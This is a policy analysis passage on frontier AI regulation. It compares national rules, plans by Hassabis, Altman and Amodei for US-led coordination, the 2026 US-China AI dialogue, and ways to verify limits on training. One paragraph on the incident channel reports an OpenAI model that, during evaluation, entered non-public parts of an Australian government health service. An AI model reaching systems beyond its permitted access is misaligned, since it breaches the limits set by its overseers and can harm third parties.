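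China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch, but its review can also focus heavily on political content, which is a warning to Americans who want a licensing body. An American approval process would need a statutory list of the risks officials may consider, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, so that a future administration couldn't add opinions it disliked to the list.

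### South Korea, Britain and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns matters such as labelling AI-generated content and the use of AI in sensitive fields like health care, but one article covers very large models. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions on how advanced and influential the model is. Officials reportedly knew of no model that met all these criteria when the law took effect.

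The ministry can investigate a violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The frontier article is therefore useful mainly as a legal basis for Korea to build on.

Britain, by contrast, built a testing institute without passing a frontier AI statute. The government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, after an initial commitment of £100 million, and staffed it partly with researchers from leading laboratories. The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but it depends on companies' consent and can't demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

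Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, has no rules specific to frontier models and no penalties. Companies have a general responsibility to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance. Existing laws, including those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

### The designs compared

| | Trigger | Duty before release | Who checks | Power to withdraw a model | Maximum penalty |
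|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risk | The developer, with outside evaluators under the code. The AI Office can run its own tests | Yes, by a request backed by fines | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people | Security assessment and registration | The developer or an outside assessor, then the CAC | Yes, it can order the service suspended | Depends on other laws |
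| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations plus further conditions | Assess and reduce risk, and report to the ministry | The developer, then the ministry | It can order a company to stop or correct a violation | 30 million won |
| United Kingdom | None in law | None | The AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | None specific to frontier models | None |
| Japan | None specific to frontier models | None | The government can look into harm after the fact | None specific to frontier models | None |

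The European and American texts are alike partly because some of the same people were involved in both. CSIS notes that Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before helping to write the EU code, and that Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the California report that led to SB 53. The similarity between the texts is therefore not independent evidence that their rules work.

### Delays, costs and changed behaviour

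China offers the clearest case of a delayed release. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, five and a half months later, after the authorities had cleared it. The rules were still in draft for part of that time. The 346 registrations that followed suggest the process became more routine.

Europe's best-known AI release delays are weak evidence about the effect of its frontier rules, because they came before the act's general-purpose chapter applied and were mainly due to privacy regulators. Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, months after its American launch, and Meta withheld some Llama models in 2024. Since the act requires notice but not approval, any delay it causes should come mostly from the time a company needs to finish its tests and paperwork. Companies don't publish how long that takes, and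 it would be worth asking them before Congress writes similar duties.

Good cost figures are missing too. The estimates that accompanied the AI Act's first draft in 2021 covered high-risk systems, because the chapter on general-purpose models didn't exist yet. For a US law, the relevant figure is the extra cost to a company that already complies in Europe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have promised to give the AI Office unredacted frameworks and model reports, so sending similar documents to Washington should be fairly cheap. Meta would have to do more new work if Congress followed the code closely.

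The evidence on behaviour is better, but limited. OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face gave a regulator information that California's law did not require. xAI accepted the code's chapter on safety but not the other two. On the other hand, the EU's duties on risk and security had applied for almost a year when the summer's break-ins happened. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, so the incidents are better evidence of how the duties work without enforcement than of how the full regime works.

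Britain's institute has no legal power, but its work has led to changes in products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, and that it had fixed some of them in response. But the institute's access depends on each company's goodwill. TIME reported that Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release, too late to find flaws before users did. The United States has the same problem because CAISI's agreements are voluntary. Requiring companies to hand over models before release would fix it, even if the government had no power to block a launch.

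## Starting with national adoption and extending it abroad

A law from Congress requiring developers to hand over their models before release would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in the United States. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still want to start with rules in the United States or among its allies and bring in other countries later. They disagree mainly about what would persuade those countries to join.

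### Three plans that begin with the United States

Hassabis relies mostly on example to extend standards abroad. He calls the American standards body "a strong starting point" for shared international standards, and hopes other countries will then agree on how to manage the most serious risks. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, he wanted the body to work closely with "the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

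Altman would offer other countries access to the technology through an international forum, an idea he raised at the same summit and set out in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together governments and independent experts to set standards and analyse what models can do. Countries and companies that followed its rules would get the technology. For example, a country that adopted the forum's testing rules might get early use of a model that finds flaws in its power grid's software.

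It is unclear whether China could join. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters at the summit that the forum was for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor. But one of Altman's models for the forum is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged during the Cold War.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies. Its members would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, help defend one another, and refuse to use AI for repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would gradually admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

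In September, Amodei put this into a three-step plan: evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The steps don't have to happen strictly in order. By November, he described the third step as safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

| | Hassabis | Altman | Amodei |
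|---|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | A US standards body | A US-led international forum | Evaluators inside companies, then a coalition of democracies |
| Why others would join | A working example, and access to the American market | Access to advanced AI | Chips, shared economic benefits and mutual defence |
| China's place | Its frontier models must pass the tests to be sold in the United States | Unclear | Outside the coalition unless it meets the standards, but a partner in safety talks |

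### How a national rule reaches other countries

Hassabis's plan would use access to the American market as leverage. For example, a foreign developer that earns $300 million a year from American customers would probably pay $20 million for the American assessment. Since companies usually sell the same model in many countries, customers elsewhere would get a tested model too, although the company could switch off the model's filters outside the United States.

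That leverage is weak against a Chinese developer that has few American customers or gives its weights away. American regulators could forbid cloud companies to host an untested model, which would prevent many businesses from using it but wouldn't stop a hacker with their own hardware. Axios reports that Hassabis thinks open-source models that no government controls could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

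Finance offers an encouraging precedent. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to write standards against money laundering. Brookings points out that the standards were not voluntary in practice, because a country that ignored them could be blacklisted. National regulators likewise enforce the bank capital rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Both bodies began with rich countries and later admitted China, FATF in 2007 and the Basel Committee in 2009. But China badly needed the international financial system and couldn't build a replacement, whereas it already has its own AI industry.

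Chips give the United States more leverage. About 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, according to a UN panel's report summarized in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Chip controls can also affect open-weight models, because a laboratory needs chips to train a model before releasing its weights.

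However, the controls give China no reason to adopt safety rules if the United States intends to keep them regardless of what China does. Under Amodei's plan, China could in theory earn access to chips, but it would have to give up AI-powered repression, which its government is very unlikely to do. The September essay also called for Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

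Rules can also spread through shared tests. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and six other countries formed a network of national AI institutes. If the institutes accepted each other's results, Britain's could test a model for biological risks while the American one, CAISI, tested its hacking ability, and the developer would not have to repeat either test. China isn't a member, but the institutes can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's in 2025. They can warn people about a dangerous model, but they can't recall it.

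The last route, copying, requires the least of other governments. China could add an American test for pathogen risks to its own registration standard without joining anything or admitting where the test came from. If it also applied the test to developers that publish their weights, it could stop a dangerous Chinese open-weight model before release, which no American market rule can do. China also has good reason of its own to do this, since a pandemic would kill Chinese people too.

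### The US-China talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026, gives the Chinese account). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

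On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

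An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If this had happened to a Chinese ministry, its officials would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might well have suspected the US government. A quick message that a company had lost control of a test could have stopped them from retaliating.

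Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it covers or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A simple first criterion would cover any case in which one country's model enters the other's government or infrastructure systems without permission.

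In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). There appears to be no public report that the November round of the dialogue took place separately from the leaders' meeting.

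### The argument for including China from the start

Critics of the national-first approach object that a national rule only changes who is ahead. Suppose American developers lead by nine months, the midpoint of Amodei's range of six to twelve, and an American pacing law slows them to eight months' worth of progress a year while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead would shrink by four months a year and disappear after two years and three months.

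The example probably exaggerates, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down somewhat if those models came out later. The objection also applies mainly to limits on development. Incident reports and annual audits take some staff time but hardly delay the next model, so the United States can require them without worrying much about China.

Amodei would use export controls to slow China down as well and protect the lead. In the example, the controls would have to cut China's rate of progress by a third to keep the lead constant. This might work for a year or two, but the better the controls work, the less China has to gain from a deal that freezes the current order. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten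 "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Others would take up pacing with China while American legislation is still under discussion. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to raise pacing in September, define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that they use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. IFP addresses this recommendation to the US government and separately urges Congress to ensure companies can build data centres in America, so it evidently sees no conflict between talking to China and competing with it.

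Some researchers think only a treaty would be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's AI. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. If they are right about that risk, a lead over China is worth very little, because the first country to build such a system would be in as much danger as the second.

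Countries would still need national laws to carry out a treaty. The US government currently has no clear statutory power to limit how large a model an American company trains, so it would need new legislation before it could promise China to enforce such a limit. China would be unwise to accept a promise that depended on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. Congress could pass a law that gave the government this power but allowed it to wait for a matching Chinese commitment before using it. The United States could then make a credible offer without first giving up its lead.

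### Who else accepts American leadership

Countries other than China may also dislike standards that come from the United States, especially if American companies helped write them. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei urged leaders at the G7 summit to "resist the temptation to splinter" on AI policy while the Trump administration was still blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Those restrictions weakened the American offer of access, because they cut off allies that Washington had not accused of breaking any rule.

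Altman's forum could address that by publishing the reasons for which access can be withdrawn, requiring notice and giving a right of appeal. Without such protections, a cautious government might prefer an open-weight model that is some months behind, since nobody can switch it off.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, calls Amodei's case for government power over releases important but, as the title indicates, sees limits to the coalition. One obvious difficulty is deciding which countries count as democracies. The nearest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June summit, including Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy. It has no rules for testing frontier models, so it covers the commercial half of what Amodei wants but not the safety half.

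China is building a rival organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai a year later. It will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and nothing public suggests that it would inspect Chinese laboratories. At the conference, Xi Jinping also called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

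The United Nations has the broadest membership but the least power. All 193 member states could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate beyond that, according to Tanner and colleagues. The UN's 40-member scientific panel, which has a three-year term, made no policy recommendations in its first report because its chairs thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

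In the UN's consultations, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This suggests that a forum offering only safety rules will interest many governments less than one that also offers computing power, training or early access to models. Altman's plan fits governments' priorities better than Hassabis's does.

Brookings wants the G7 to accept the companies' offer of common standards if governments and civil society help write them and governments enforce them. These conditions would make the standards more acceptable abroad. Brookings would also extend the standards to competition and access to computing power. That might make them more acceptable too, but it would slow agreement, and the G7 has no special expertise in settling disputes about access to computing power that its members haven't settled at home.

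### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit AI development is worth little if either side can cheat unnoticed. The easiest thing to check is a large data centre. Assume that each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would then look like this:

| Number of chips | Time needed | Power |
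|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 140 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 chips uses more power than 100,000 average American homes, and satellites can see its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A government could hide 1,000 chips in an office block, but it would wait more than three years for the result. A site with 10,000 chips is the hard case because it uses 14 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do, so inspectors would have to go inside to find out what it is for.

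Inspectors could also keep track of the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so a register could begin at the factory. Afterwards, a trusted server could test where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, since no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. A slower response doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be slow. The chip must also hold a secret key that its owner can't copy, or another machine could respond in its place. Chips that China makes itself would need a similar system or regular on-site inspections.

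Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether one snapshot leads to the next. If a developer reported only half its training, inspectors would find chips whose time was unaccounted for. The inspectors would have to work on computers that both countries trusted, because otherwise they could leave with a copy of the model.

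Engineers are now trying to turn such ideas into working systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in the newsletter amodo, describes work on overall schemes and their basic components. It calls for many more teams to build designs that can check specific claims, for example that a data center is used only to serve customers and never to train models.

It is getting harder to check whether a developer is using its chips to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Counting chips also doesn't detect better training methods, which let a developer do more with the same hardware. The ban on dangerous research that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore be much harder to verify than their limit on training.

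Inspectors also cannot reliably find copies of a finished model, so a country that promised to delete a dangerous model could keep a copy. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment, including the proposed waiting period. But the United States is unlikely to let Chinese officials read Anthropic's internal messages, and China is just as unlikely to let American officials read DeepSeek's. Both countries might accept evaluators from a third country, though each would worry about whom the evaluators really worked for.

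### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Altman's comparison with the IAEA is attractive because the agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades, including in countries that distrust one another. The agency was founded in 1957, but most of its power to inspect comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the treaty must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology. That bargain resembles Altman's offer of AI to countries that follow the rules.

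IAEA inspectors can do something close to a bank audit. For each site, they calculate

missing material = starting stock + deliveries − shipments − final stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and has 97 left, 8 kilograms are missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurements are never perfect, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and dust samples to decide whether someone has stolen or diverted the material.

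An agency could keep similar accounts for AI chips, which, like plutonium, are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. This accounting wouldn't detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The final stock would still match the starting stock, so the formula would give zero.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays about the same, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more sites. Nuclear inspectors can also measure how enriched a batch of uranium is, which shows fairly clearly whether it suits a power station or a bomb, but the same AI chips can train either a medical model or a hacking model.

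The most important difference is whom the rules restrain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, and the IAEA mainly checks that others don't build any. As SiliconANGLE notes, the United States and the Soviet Union went on building up their arsenals after the agency was created. An AI version could help stop a small country from secretly training a dangerous model, but a pacing agreement most needs to restrain the United States and China, because they have the most advanced AI.

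A better precedent for that is the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 to eliminate their shorter- and intermediate-range land-based missiles. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. Both rivals had something to give up, as the United States and China would in AI. However, missiles are much easier to count than training methods. The treaty also collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

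The IAEA has also failed to stop some countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't punish anyone, and China and the United States can each veto the Council's response. An AI agency would have the same weakness unless its members agreed on penalties in advance, such as an automatic loss of chip supplies.

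### Acting before there is an agreement

Supporters of national rules reply that waiting for an international agreement would mean having no rules. Thirteen years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the treaty that gave it most of its inspection powers. Two thirds of the US Senate would also have to support a formal treaty, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart Trump and Xi still were in November. If AI develops as fast as the laboratories expect, a process that takes ten years would come too late.

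Rivalry between the United States and China has held up international rules, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues, and a purely national law would do little to reduce that rivalry. But some domestic work makes a later agreement easier. American officials who have spent a year checking training runs at home will know which methods work and which companies can evade. They can then offer China a tested method instead of a general principle.

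Limits on nuclear testing followed that order. In 1959 the United States began a research programme, later known as Project Vela, to detect nuclear explosions from a distance. Four years later it agreed with the Soviet Union and Britain to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, mainly because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but it took effect only in 1990, two years after American and Soviet scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment.

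An AI agreement could begin in the same way, with a limit on the largest training runs and regular visits to the largest data centres. It could cover research methods and smaller runs only once there was a way to check them. This would leave out much of what worries Scher and colleagues. But the United States and China could start testing verification methods now, through the dialogue they have already agreed to, while Congress debates its own law.
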